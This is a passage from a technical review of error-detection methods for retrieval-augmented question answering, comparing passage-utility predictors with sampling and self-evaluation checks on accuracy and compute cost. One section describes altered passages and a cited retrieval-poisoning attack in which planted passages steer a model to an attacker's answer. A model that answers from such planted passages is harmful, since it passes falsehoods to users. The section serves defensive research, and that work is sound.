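| Answer perplexity only | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Best combination after generation | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The best early prediction is about as accurate as the perplexity of the finished answer, and combining the two is clearly better than using either alone. The two therefore contain partly different information, which supports Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's suggestion to combine the utility score with the answer's probability.

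As Tian and colleagues increased the number of passages from two to ten, the early predictions became less accurate and answer perplexity became more accurate. With ten passages, the early signals added little.

Passage utility seems to do better than these weighted sums. If answers are simply right or wrong, an AUROC can be converted to a rank correlation:

correlation = √(12 × share wrong × share right) × (AUROC − 0.5)

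On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, passage utility had an AUROC of 0.77, and 39% of the answers were wrong. Together, these figures give a correlation of about 0.46. The best early combination in the other study reached 0.33. The comparison is rough because the studies used different versions of Llama, retrievers and ways of marking answers. But an encoder that processes the text of the question and passages has more to learn from than a predictor that uses only a few summary scores.

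Dado and colleagues tested an encoder of this kind, but trained it on 24,000 questions to predict the gain from retrieval rather than whether the answer was right. It takes the question and all five passages together. They compared it with predictors that use more information, in all 36 combinations of two QA models (Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B), two retrievers, three question sets and three measures of answer quality. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual gain.

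| Predictor | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder: question and passages | 0.36 | 0.12–0.50 |
| Probe of the QA model's internal state before it answers | 0.48 | 0.35–0.61 |
| Encoder: question, passages and the answer given with them | 0.50 | 0.30–0.72 |
| Encoder: question, passages and the answers with and without them | 0.67 | 0.45–0.89 |

Scores based on the question alone mostly had correlations of about 0.1 or less, and simple statistics of the retriever's scores mostly reached 0.1 to 0.2. The encoder that processes the passages did much better, and adding the answer improved it further.

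The probe recovers most of that improvement without a finished answer. It adds small trainable components to the QA model and predicts answer quality from the numbers in its final layer, once for the question alone and once for the question with passages. In one test on TriviaQA, Dado and colleagues let the model write a few tokens before applying the probe. The correlation rose most with the first tokens and levelled off at about eight, so much of the information an answer gives about its quality is available almost as soon as the model starts writing. But the probe has to read the model's internal state, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

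The figure of 0.67 probably overstates how much the answer would help identify errors, because an encoder given two identical answers can detect that the gain is zero but not whether the answers are right.

Even a fairly good prediction of gain changes the final accuracy only slightly. Dado and colleagues used the probe's predictions to decide, for each question, whether to give Falcon3-10B the passages BM25 found. GPT-4o scored the answers. On Natural Questions, the average score was 0.48 when the model always received the passages and 0.50 when the probe's predictions were used, while perfect decisions would have given 0.56. The improvement on TriviaQA was similar, from 0.76 to 0.78, but on HotpotQA it was less than 0.01.

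A third study, *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), compares per-passage scores with signals from the model's reasoning. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Gemma-3-4B with ten passages per question. UDCG, an existing method, shows the model each passage separately. Its score combines how relevant the model judges the passage to be with the probability that the model would answer from it instead of declining. The score's rank correlation with correct answers, averaged over five question sets, was between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on the model.

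The researchers' own method prompts the model to reason step by step over all ten passages and cite the passage behind each step. A passage gets credit if the model cites it, but less or none if the model declines to answer. This raised the average correlation to between 0.60 and 0.64. If 35% of answers are wrong, a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, and one of 0.64 to about 0.89. However, some of the improvement may come from refusals, which get little credit and are unlikely to match the reference answer. A system can already detect its own refusals, so catching them is less useful than catching a wrong answer that the model presents as right.

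One result from the same study seems to conflict with the success of passage utility. eRAG gives the model one passage at a time and marks each answer against the reference, much as Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata do to obtain their labels. Saleminezhad and colleagues found that eRAG's scores had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.06 with correct answers on PopQA, the dataset where predicted utility did best, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87. Some of the difference may come from how the two methods combine passage scores. eRAG's formula accounts for each passage's rank among the ten, whereas passage utility takes the highest of five scores, so one good passage is enough for a high score wherever it ranks.

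## Where does passage utility fail, and does it transfer?

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata give an example of each kind of mistake the predictor makes, a wrong answer with a high score and a right answer with a low one. Gemma2-9B gave both answers, to questions from TriviaQA.

### A tribute band and six film composers

The reference answer to "One Step Behind is a tribute act to which band?" is "North London Invaders", an early name of the British band Madness. Two of the five retrieved passages are about "Two Steps Behind", a song by Def Leppard, and the predictor scored them 3.29 and 2.42. Gemma2-9B answered "Def Leppard" when given either passage alone, and "Furniture", another British band, when given all five. A score of 3.29 converts to a 0.96 probability that the model will answer correctly, so the wrong answer looks reliable.

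The highest-scoring passage leads to a wrong answer even on its own, so the maximum rule doesn't cause this failure. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata point to the words the passages share with the question. Shared words can't be the whole explanation, since a passage about the Split Enz song "One Step Ahead" scored only −2.93. The first Def Leppard passage also has the word "band" directly before the name, which may have made it resemble an answer to "which band".

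Repeated sampling misses the same error. All ten samples were "Furniture", so the entropy is 0, and a system that flagged answers if either check rated them risky would still miss this one.

The predictor's second mistake is on the question about what six film composers have in common. The three printed passages are all about Alan Menken, and the predictor scored them −2.22, −2.30 and −2.31, or a probability of about 0.1 each. Gemma2-9B answered correctly from each of the three alone and from all five together. It was using what it had learned in training, so the predictor could score these passages well only if it had learned from earlier answers that Gemma2-9B can name Oscar winners for film music without help from a passage. Semantic entropy is also high for this question, so both checks would raise a false alarm.

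Julka tested a rule that accepted an answer only if the samples agreed, the passages supported it and the retrieval looked sound. The rule accepted only 7.7% of answers, but 91.9% of those were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. Julka's system searched a knowledge graph, and passage utility was not among the checks.

### Questions of a new kind

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested how well a predictor handles unfamiliar questions by training one on SQuAD for Gemma2-9B and applying it to the other datasets. They also trained a single predictor on a mixture of five datasets. The table gives the AUROC of each version, with semantic entropy and p(true) for comparison. The worked examples for p(true) came from SQuAD.

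| Test questions | Utility, trained on the same set | Utility, trained on SQuAD | Utility, trained on the mixture | p(true), SQuAD examples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| WebQuestions | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| PopQA | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RefuNQ | – | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

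When the training questions come from SQuAD, the predictor's average over the first four sets falls from 0.79 to 0.69. This only matches semantic entropy, so on unfamiliar questions the predictor loses the lead that training gave it, though it still does clearly better on TriviaQA. Self-evaluation's average also drops, from 0.74 to 0.66, when its examples come from SQuAD.

To explain the drop, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata looked at ten WebQuestions questions on which the predictor trained on WebQuestions had correctly predicted whether the answer was right and the one trained on SQuAD had not. The SQuAD predictor's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the retriever's relevance scores, compared with −0.32 for the WebQuestions predictor. They suggest that a predictor with too little training on a kind of question falls back on general similarity between question and passage.

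The correlation may be lower on a random sample of questions. SQuAD may also contribute to this habit, because a passage that resembles one of its questions is often the paragraph the question was written from.

The predictor must have learned more than similarity. On the four ordinary sets, the SQuAD predictor's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.17 higher than the AUROC of the retriever's relevance score, which was measured for Gemma2-9B on the development questions.

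### Does similarity explain the result on RefuNQ?

The predictor tested on RefuNQ was also trained on SQuAD, and it did well on RefuNQ. This may be because it relies on similarity between questions and passages, and passages match invented names poorly, but this is an inference that the researchers did not test.

Comparing RefuNQ with Natural Questions, its source, gives a rough check. On the earlier estimate that 38% of RefuNQ questions contain an invented name, 100 questions produce about 60 wrong answers, 38 of them to invented names and 22 to real questions. If the predictor handles the real questions as well as it handles Natural Questions, at 0.65, then its AUROC on the invented ones, A, has to satisfy:

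0.79 = (38/60) × A + (22/60) × 0.65

This gives an A of about 0.87, so the predictor would be good at separating invented names from questions the model answers correctly, and mediocre at the rest. That fits the similarity explanation.

The predictor trained on the mixture makes the explanation less certain. It does better than the SQuAD predictor on the four ordinary sets, which suggests that it relies less on similarity, but it also reaches 0.79 on RefuNQ. Both predictors may have learned something narrower, such as giving a low score when the passage lacks the name in the question. The retriever's relevance scores on RefuNQ would help decide between these explanations, but the published results include them only for the five development sets.

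Either way, a success on invented names says little about errors like "Furniture", where the passage matches the question too well.

### One predictor for several tasks or models

A developer doesn't need a separate predictor for every question set, because one predictor can be trained on a mixture of them. The mixture contains 35,474 questions: 10,000 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, 3,000 from PopQA, and all of WebQuestions. The predictor trained on it scores within 0.02 of the separate predictors on every set except Natural Questions, where it scores 0.07 lower. It was trained on only about a quarter as many Natural Questions examples as the separate predictor, but the same was true of TriviaQA, where its score dropped little.

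However, all the ordinary test questions came from datasets in the training mixture. The experiment shows that one small encoder can learn five tasks at once, but it did not test the encoder on a sixth. A better test would leave one dataset out of the mixture and measure the AUROC on that dataset.

Changing the QA model did much less harm than changing the questions. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata applied predictors trained on Gemma2-9B's answers to Gemma2-27B.

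| Test questions | Trained on 27B's answers | Trained on 9B's answers | p(true), judged by 27B | p(true), judged by 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| WebQuestions | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| PopQA | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| RefuNQ | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

A developer could therefore collect training answers from a cheaper model. But this pair is an easy case, because the two models belong to the same family and answer almost the same share of questions correctly. Applying a predictor trained on Gemma to Llama, or to a much stronger model, would be a harder test. If the new model stores more facts, the old predictor will give low scores to passages even when the new model answers correctly with them, as happened with the composers.

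The researchers propose training an existing predictor further on a smaller number of new examples, but they did not test how many it would need. WebQuestions, which has fewer than 2,500 training questions, gives some idea of how well predictors do with little training data. Its predictors scored 0.68 to 0.72, the lowest of any dataset, though this may be because its questions are harder.

### Questions that need several passages

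One question in HotpotQA asks for the current name of the home ground of the club that lost a 2003 Australian football final. A passage about the final might name the club, and another about the club might name the ground. The QA model should fail with either passage alone, so both should get low scores. The system would then flag a correct answer as likely wrong, because the model can answer correctly when it has both passages.

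Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained predictors on HotpotQA to measure the damage, which turned out to be small.

| Signal | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage utility | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| p(true) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Passage utility scores 0.01 to 0.05 lower than its average over the six other sets. Self-evaluation scores 0.03 to 0.06 higher than its average, and overtakes passage utility for every model except Gemma2-9B.

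One reason the loss is small is that few of these questions required more than one passage. The researchers inspected 100 development questions by hand. In 48 of them, Gemma2-9B answered correctly from just one of the passages the question was meant to need. In another 29, the retriever had found nothing useful and the model answered wrongly from the full set of passages, so a low maximum was correct.

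They then removed the retriever and gave Gemma2-9B the passages that HotpotQA's creators had marked as necessary, first one at a time and then together. Of 500 test questions, the model could answer 475 from a single passage, 13 only with more than one, and 12 not at all. For the 13, the researchers added the necessary passages where the search had failed completely. The predictor wrongly gave low scores in six of the 13 cases (46%), but with so few questions the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 71%.

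The figure of 475 is surprisingly high. In Joren and colleagues' test, the larger Gemma2-27B answered only 64% of HotpotQA questions correctly even when the passages were sufficient. Part of the difference may arise because a question passes if any one passage leads to a right answer, which gives the model several attempts. Some HotpotQA questions also have yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess. We can therefore conclude from the 13 questions that HotpotQA is a weak test of the maximum rule, but not how the rule would perform on questions that truly need several facts.

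MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, would be a better test. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026), a system that searched once and then answered got 18.6% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, but only 4.4% of MuSiQue questions.

### Scoring a passage in the light of the others

*Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, by Akriti Jain and Aparna Garimella of Adobe Research, changes the training labels to reflect how passages are used together. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 first answers a question from all its passages and cites the passage behind each step. GPT-4o then rates every passage from 1 to 5 for its role in that reasoning. A passage that names the losing football club can get a high rating even though it doesn't contain the final answer. The encoder RoBERTa-large then learns to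 predict these ratings.

The encoder still receives only the question and one passage. It can learn which kinds of passage tend to form a useful link, but it cannot check whether the rest of the chain is present. This matters little for choosing passages, which is what Jain and Garimella tested. On HotpotQA, where each question comes with two necessary passages and eight distractors, the encoder's top five contained 98% of the necessary passages, compared with 86% for GPT-4o without training. On MuSiQue, the figures were 73% and 50%.

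The missing check could matter a great deal for detecting errors. If the retriever finds the passage about the club but not the one about its ground, the first can still get a high score, and the maximum rule would then mark the answer as safe. A check built on these scores would need another rule, perhaps one that requires every necessary link. The labels also come from o1's reasoning, so they don't record the mistakes that a particular QA model makes.

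Jain and Garimella tested one possible remedy, which was to give all the passages at once to Llama models with one and eight billion parameters. This improved the scores only slightly on two question sets, and it did much worse than scoring passages separately on MuSiQue, which has 20 passages per question. They suspect that the models overlooked passages in the middle of the long input.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest a different remedy, which they have not tested. Some systems split a complex question into simpler ones and answer each in turn, and passage utility could score the passages for each one.

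### Varying the search as well as the answer

In such systems, the model often writes a short piece of reasoning and a search query, receives new passages, and repeats this until it can answer. A mistake in an early query can affect every later step. Soudani and colleagues designed a check for these systems called R2C (retrieval-augmented reasoning consistency).

R2C first lets the system answer normally. It then picks a random step and changes it in one of three ways:

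- It rewords the search query.
- It instructs the model to treat the passages found so far as unhelpful and to write a new query.
- It asks the model, after the final step, whether the passages support the answer and whether the answer is complete, and lets it search again if not.

The system continues from the changed step to a new answer. After B repetitions, the confidence in the original answer is the share of new answers that agree with it:

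confidence = (new answers that match the original) / B

R2C varies the passages as well as the answer, whereas ordinary sampling keeps the prompt fixed. It retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 when the system restarted each time. In a case like the Osireion, a reworded query might retrieve passages about the right temple, and the answers would then disagree.

With Qwen2.5-7B and ten repetitions, R2C averaged an AUROC of 0.82 across five systems and three question sets, compared with 0.77 for p(true) and 0.58 for semantic entropy. Its average was 0.85 on PopQA and 0.81 on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

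Soudani and colleagues cite passage utility but did not include it among the 13 methods they compared with R2C. In separate tests with Gemma2-9B on HotpotQA, R2C scored between 0.77 and 0.82, depending on the system, and passage utility scored 0.78. These scores don't show which method is better, because the R2C tests used systems that searched repeatedly, a different retriever, and a stricter criterion under which an answer was right only if it matched the reference exactly.

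### Passages that state something false

A harder problem arises when a passage is fluent, relevant and wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) created such passages by altering true ones. For the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you?'", Setiawan took a passage that names Tami Lynn, changed the name to Anne Archer and left the rest as it was, including the singer's birthplace. The model received this passage with four others that didn't contain the answer, and the right response was to decline to answer.

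Setiawan tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 532 altered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table shows the share of these questions that the models answered anyway. The last column measures overcaution, the share of questions a model declined to answer although the passages were good and it had answered correctly under the second instruction.

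| Instruction or check | Answered from altered passages | Right answers lost with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passages | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Decline if the passages lack the information | 41.6% | 0% by definition |
| The same, after reasoning step by step | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Decline if the model's answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

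When the passages lacked the answer, the models told to decline answered at most 1% of the time. When the passages were altered to give a false name, these models answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated that name. The instruction tells the models to check whether the passages contain enough information, and the altered passages do, even though the information is false.

Setiawan did not test passage utility, but the predictor's design suggests it would fail in the same way. The passage about Anne Archer differs from the original by one name, so its score, and therefore the answer's, should be nearly as high.

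Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata argue that training can teach a predictor to recognise misleading evidence. That is plausible for a passage like the one about the retailer Target, because comparing it with the question shows that it is about something else. The same comparison would not reveal that a name in a passage had been altered. Adding altered passages to the training data would give the predictor pairs of almost identical texts with opposite labels. To tell them apart on a new question, the predictor would need to have stored the correct fact, and an encoder with 110 million parameters can store far fewer facts than the QA model.

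The last two checks in Setiawan's table use the QA model's memory as a second source of information, but they discard many right answers and fail when the memory contains the same error as the passage. Setiawan suggests looking for agreement among passages or running a second search on an independent source, but leaves both for later work.

The weakness is more serious in a collection that outsiders can add to than in one such as Wikipedia, where deliberate alterations may be rare. Setiawan cites an earlier attack in which five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. A planted passage that closely matches the question and states an answer outright has the features that lead to a high utility score.

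### Facts that change and answers that grow longer

A passage can also become false without anyone altering it. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia names Theresa May as Britain's prime minister. A predictor trained that year would have correctly learned to score such a passage highly, and it would give the same score today. Updating the collection helps, because the predictor can then score a passage that names the current prime minister. But if the old passage remains, both may score highly, and the maximum score doesn't show which one the QA model used.

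Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata don't measure this, because their passages come from a single copy of Wikipedia. They note that people who monitor a question-answering system could supply the new examples the predictor then needs by marking answers right or wrong and recording how well the passages support them. This would also show which scores have gone out of date, but only for the questions they check.

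Long answers are also difficult because one score has to cover many claims. The tests cut answers off at 50 tokens, so one right-or-wrong label was usually enough, but a paragraph may contain ten claims from several passages. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. The highest passage score would at best describe the claim with the strongest evidence, and an editor couldn't use it to find which sentence to correct.

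For long answers, a developer could train a predictor on the share of claims that are right, or turn each claim into a question and score the passages for it. The second option would require the finished answer, so the check could no longer run before the model writes anything. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata leave long answers to future work, partly because it is hard to judge whether they are correct. Soudani and colleagues restrict R2C to short answers too.

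### Newer models and other subjects

The published tests used four QA models, all from 2024, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Later studies of related checks also use small or older models. R2C's tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-4o-mini. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in retrieval systems, reports its main comparison for Llama-3.1-8B.

The only direct evidence about model size is a comparison of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, in which passage utility's average was almost the same. The two models are too close in size to predict the result for a much stronger model. Such a model would answer more questions from memory, and its remaining errors might depend less on what any one passage contains. A predictor trained on its answers could adapt to some of this. Training requires only the model's answers, not its internal probabilities, so a developer could also train a predictor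 for a model available only as an online service.

The subject matter may be as important as the model. The published tests cover trivia, encyclopaedia facts and web searches. In *URAG*, the effect of retrieval on Llama-3.1-8B varied greatly by field. Most retrieval methods raised its accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, from 0.45 to about 0.7. On ODEX, a set of programming tasks, the model scored 0.88 without passages, and no method improved on that. If passages don't change the answer, a passage score can only reflect how hard the question is for the model, and a predictor trained on trivia has had little chance to learn which programming questions are hard.

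## What does each check cost for one question?

Passage utility and p(true) are about equally accurate with Llama-3.1-8B on answerable questions, so the choice between them depends largely on cost.

### Counting the calls

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata measure cost in calls, each of which runs a model once on one input. The table gives their counts for N samples and R passages, then for the ten samples and five passages they used. The last column counts only the calls the check adds, since a system has to generate one answer anyway.

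| Check | Calls | With N = 10 and R = 5 | Added to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 generation | 1 generation | Almost nothing |
| Sequence entropy | N + 1 generations | 11 generations | 10 generations |
| Semantic entropy | N + 1 generations, N(N − 1)/2 entailment calls | 11 generations, 45 entailment calls | 10 generations, 45 entailment calls |
| p(true) | N + 1 generations, 1 self-evaluation | 11 generations, 1 self-evaluation | 10 generations, 1 self-evaluation |
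| Passage utility | R encoder passes | 5 encoder passes | 5 encoder passes |

The researchers' count for passage utility leaves out the answer itself, but their other counts include it, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Perplexity adds almost no computation because the QA model has already calculated the probability of every token it wrote.

The 45 entailment calls cover each pair of the ten answers once. Testing entailment in both directions can take two passes per pair, or 90 in all. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group would require testing fewer pairs, only nine if all ten answers agree.

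### From calls to operations

Calls are a crude measure, because one run of a nine-billion-parameter model takes far more work than one run of a small encoder. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, but attention is a small part of the computation for prompts of this length.

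Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata plot their methods at about 700, 9,000 and 13,000 input tokens per question, and the call counts indicate which figure belongs to which method. Perplexity takes about 700 tokens, the length of one prompt with five passages. Passage utility also takes about 700, because the predictor processes the same five passages one at a time. Semantic entropy uses eleven full prompts, which add up to 7,700 tokens, and the texts for the entailment calls could bring it to 9,000. The 13,000 figure then belongs to p(true). Subtracting the same eleven prompts leaves about 5,300 tokens for a self-evaluation prompt with 20 worked examples.

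| Check | Model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage utility | Encoder, 110 million parameters | 700 | 0.15 trillion |
| Semantic entropy | Gemma2-9B | 9,000 | 162 trillion |
| p(true) | Gemma2-9B | 13,000 | 234 trillion |

By this count, semantic entropy takes about 1,050 times as many operations as passage utility, and p(true) about 1,500 times as many. With Gemma2-27B as the QA model, both ratios triple, because the encoder stays the same size.

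The ratio of 1,050 somewhat overstates how much computation semantic entropy adds, because it includes the prompt for the first answer, which the system needs anyway, and treats the entailment texts as if the nine-billion-parameter model had processed them. The ten extra prompts alone have 7,000 tokens and take 126 trillion operations, about 820 times as many as passage utility takes.

Processing the prompt for the first answer takes 12.6 trillion operations. Checking passage utility adds about 1% to the work of answering, while sampling ten more answers, and processing a prompt for each, adds about 1,000%.

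### When samples share a prompt

These figures assume that the QA model processes the whole prompt again for every sample, which is unnecessary. Before writing its first token, a language model processes the prompt and stores intermediate results for each prompt token. Ten samples from the same prompt can all reuse these results. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata ran their QA models on vLLM, open-source software that supports this reuse, but their token counts seem to include the prompt eleven times.

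When the samples share a prompt, sampling adds only the tokens of the new answers. Answers are limited to 50 tokens, so ten samples add at most 500 tokens, or 9 trillion operations. That is about 60 times as many operations as passage utility takes, instead of 820 times as many. Most answers are much shorter. At five tokens each, ten samples take 0.9 trillion operations, six times as many as passage utility.

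When sampling takes this little compute, the entailment comparisons can account for most of the total. Suppose the entailment model has 400 million parameters, each comparison takes 30 tokens, and the system tests all 45 pairs in both directions. The comparisons then take 2.2 trillion operations, more than twice as many as generating the samples. Drawing five samples instead of ten would reduce the number of pairs from 45 to ten.

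Sharing also reduces the computation for p(true), but by less. The 20 worked examples are the same for every question in a task, so the system can process them once and store the results. That probably leaves about 800 new tokens in the self-evaluation prompt. Most of these belong to the five passages, which the model has to process again because they now follow the examples, and the stored results for a token depend on everything before it.

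The table compares the added operations for Gemma2-9B under these assumptions, with five-token answers.

| Check | Every prompt processed afresh | Prompts shared | Multiple of passage utility, when shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | About 0 | About 0 | – |
| Passage utility | 0.15 trillion | 0.15 trillion | 1 |
| Sequence entropy | 127 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 6 |
| Semantic entropy | 129 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 20 |
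| p(true) | 222 trillion | 15 trillion | 100 |

Even with efficient software, passage utility takes less compute than every other check except perplexity. But it takes a thousand times less than sampling only when the software is inefficient. Its advantage over p(true), the check closest to it in accuracy, shrinks less with efficient software.

### Why delay and price can differ from operations

How long a user waits depends on how fast the chip reads memory as well as on the number of operations. To generate each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma2-9B takes up 18 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100, the chip used in these experiments, reads about two trillion bytes a second, so each new token takes at least 9 milliseconds, and a 50-token answer takes at least 450. The chip can process the tokens of a prompt together, at up to 312 trillion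 operations a second, so a 700-token prompt takes at least 40 milliseconds. The answer therefore takes up about 92% of this minimum time, although it accounts for 7% of the operations.

Sampling in parallel also adds little time, because the chip has to read the parameters for every step anyway and can use them to write the next token of ten samples in about the time that one would take. A user may notice hardly any difference in speed between one answer and ten. On a busy server, though, the extra samples take capacity that the operator could have used to answer other people's questions.

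Some steps can't run in parallel. Semantic entropy can't finish grouping the answers until the slowest sample is complete. The self-evaluation in p(true) also can't start until the samples are complete, and processing its 5,300-token prompt then takes at least 0.3 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds with the examples stored. The utility predictor can start before the QA model finishes, and its five passes probably take a few milliseconds.

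Price is not always proportional to the number of operations or the delay. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and charge more for output than for input. Many charge less for cached input, which is prompt text whose stored results they can reuse, though some cache only prompts above a minimum length. The price of sampling therefore depends on the billing rules. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and a cached input token costs a tenth of the normal input price. With a 700-token prompt and a five-token answer, the first answer costs as much as 725 input tokens.

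| How the company bills the prompt for ten more samples | Added cost, in input tokens | Increase in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Full price each time | 7,250 | 1,000% |
| Cached price each time | 950 | 131% |
| No further charge | 250 | 34% |

The samples are the same in all three cases, and the delay is roughly the same. The predictor doesn't add to this bill because developers can run it on their own hardware.

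Sampling from a reasoning model takes much more computation, time and money, because the model writes out a long chain of steps before every answer. If each chain has 2,000 tokens, ten samples from a nine-billion-parameter model take 360 trillion operations, over 2,300 times as many as passage utility. Sharing the prompt hardly helps, because the prompt is now a small part of the total. At the same illustrative prices, the ten samples cost more than nine times as much as the first answer, even with cached prompts. On an A100, each chain takes at least 18 seconds, so drawing ten samples one after another takes at least three minutes.

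Passage utility takes little compute, and the amount doesn't depend on how long the QA model reasons. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested it only on models that answered directly, so its accuracy on models that reason before answering is uncertain.

### Repaying the cost of training

Unlike the other checks, passage utility has to make up for the generations used in its training, which takes five per training question. A sampling check uses ten extra generations per live question, so it could check one live question with the generations needed for two training questions.

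| Training questions | Generations | Live questions at ten samples each |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 12,370 | 1,237 |
| PopQA | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Mixture of five question sets | 177,370 | 17,737 |
| Half of Natural Questions | 197,920 | 19,792 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used all of Natural Questions, which doubles the last row to almost 40,000 live questions.

Counting only generations overstates the QA model's share of the work, because a training prompt contains one passage and has perhaps 150 tokens, compared with 700 for a live prompt. But it also leaves out the 72-billion-parameter judge, which processes a prompt of about 500 tokens for each answer. Marking one answer takes about 72 trillion operations, about 26 times as many as generating it. Processing the judge's instructions and examples once and storing the results would reduce this to about 7 trillion.

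The next table, which includes the judge, shows the estimated number of live questions a developer has to check before passage utility saves as many operations as were used to label WebQuestions for Gemma2-9B.

| Alternative check | Every prompt processed afresh | Prompts shared |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 7,200 questions | 43,000 questions |
| p(true) | 4,200 questions | 8,200 questions |

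These estimates are rough, but all are well above 1,237. Sharing prompts reduces the work of labelling, but it reduces the work of live sampling even more, so the training takes longer to break even. A service that receives 200 questions a day would break even in three weeks in the most favourable case and seven months in the least favourable. If the developer replaces the QA model every six months and needs new labels each time, the service would never break even in the least favourable case.

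A smaller judge would shorten these times. Marking answers by checking only whether they contain the reference answer would take almost no time, but would be less accurate.

Training the encoder takes another 2 to 12 hours per run. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared different loss weights, so each of the 24 predictors probably needed at least two runs. At two runs each, the whole study would have taken roughly 100 to 600 hours, but a developer with one QA model and one task needs only one predictor.

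A developer can reduce computation by sharing a predictor between tasks or models. Training one predictor on a mixture of five question sets took 27% as many generations as training a separate predictor for each set. Generating the answers with Gemma2-9B instead of Gemma2-27B takes two thirds less computation.

The questions may be the largest expense. WebQuestions came with reference answers, but a company that wants to check answers about its own documents has to either write questions and answers or generate them with a model and review them. The researchers suggest generating them semi-automatically.

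### Measured times

The estimates so far were calculated. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how long 17 versions of error checks took on one Nvidia H800 graphics card. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, and the tasks were school science questions, questions about a passage in conversation, arithmetic problems and short programs. The times include gathering the evidence that a check needs, such as extra samples. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

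| Check | Extra generations per question | Extra tokens per question | Seconds per 100 questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 3 | 10.9 | 0.58 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68 | 173.9 | 0.75 |
| Sequence entropy | 5 | 224 | 435.3 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 443.8 | 0.64 |

Semantic entropy took 99 times as long as perplexity and detected errors less well. Sequence entropy, which skips the grouping by meaning, took only 8.5 seconds less than semantic entropy. Generating the samples therefore took about 98% of semantic entropy's time, and the entailment comparisons took most of the rest.

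The times closely follow the number of tokens generated. Sampling took about 19 milliseconds per extra token and self-evaluation about 25. The software probably generated the five samples one after another, because parallel generation would have taken much less time per token. Generating them in parallel could cut sampling time from over four seconds per question to about one.

Self-evaluation in this test is simpler than p(true) with ten samples, because the model judges its answer without seeing alternatives. It still took 39 times as long as perplexity, partly because the model wrote 68 tokens per judgement, although the score depends only on the probability of the label "False". Stopping after one token might make self-evaluation much faster.

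SAR, which weights samples by how similar they are to one another, is listed at 5.1 seconds, but this figure apparently leaves out the time needed to generate the samples. SAR needs the same five samples as semantic entropy, so its total time is probably close to 440 seconds.

Li and colleagues did not test passage utility or any other check that scores passages. Their model was smaller than the QA models in the passage-utility tests, and two of the four tasks needed longer answers than trivia questions do. The ratio of 99 is therefore good evidence that extra generations take up most of the time in sampling, but it is a poor estimate of how much time passage utility would save.

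### Do extra generations buy accuracy?

A second comparison, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), counts runs of the QA model instead of seconds. It tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on an Nvidia T4, an older card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Each model answered 50 questions each from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Natural Questions, and ARC-Challenge (school science).

| Check | Extra runs of the QA model | AUROC |
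|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy, with its scores reversed | 5 | 0.527 |
| Agreement between samples | 5 | 0.638 |
| Self-evaluation | 5 | 0.688 |

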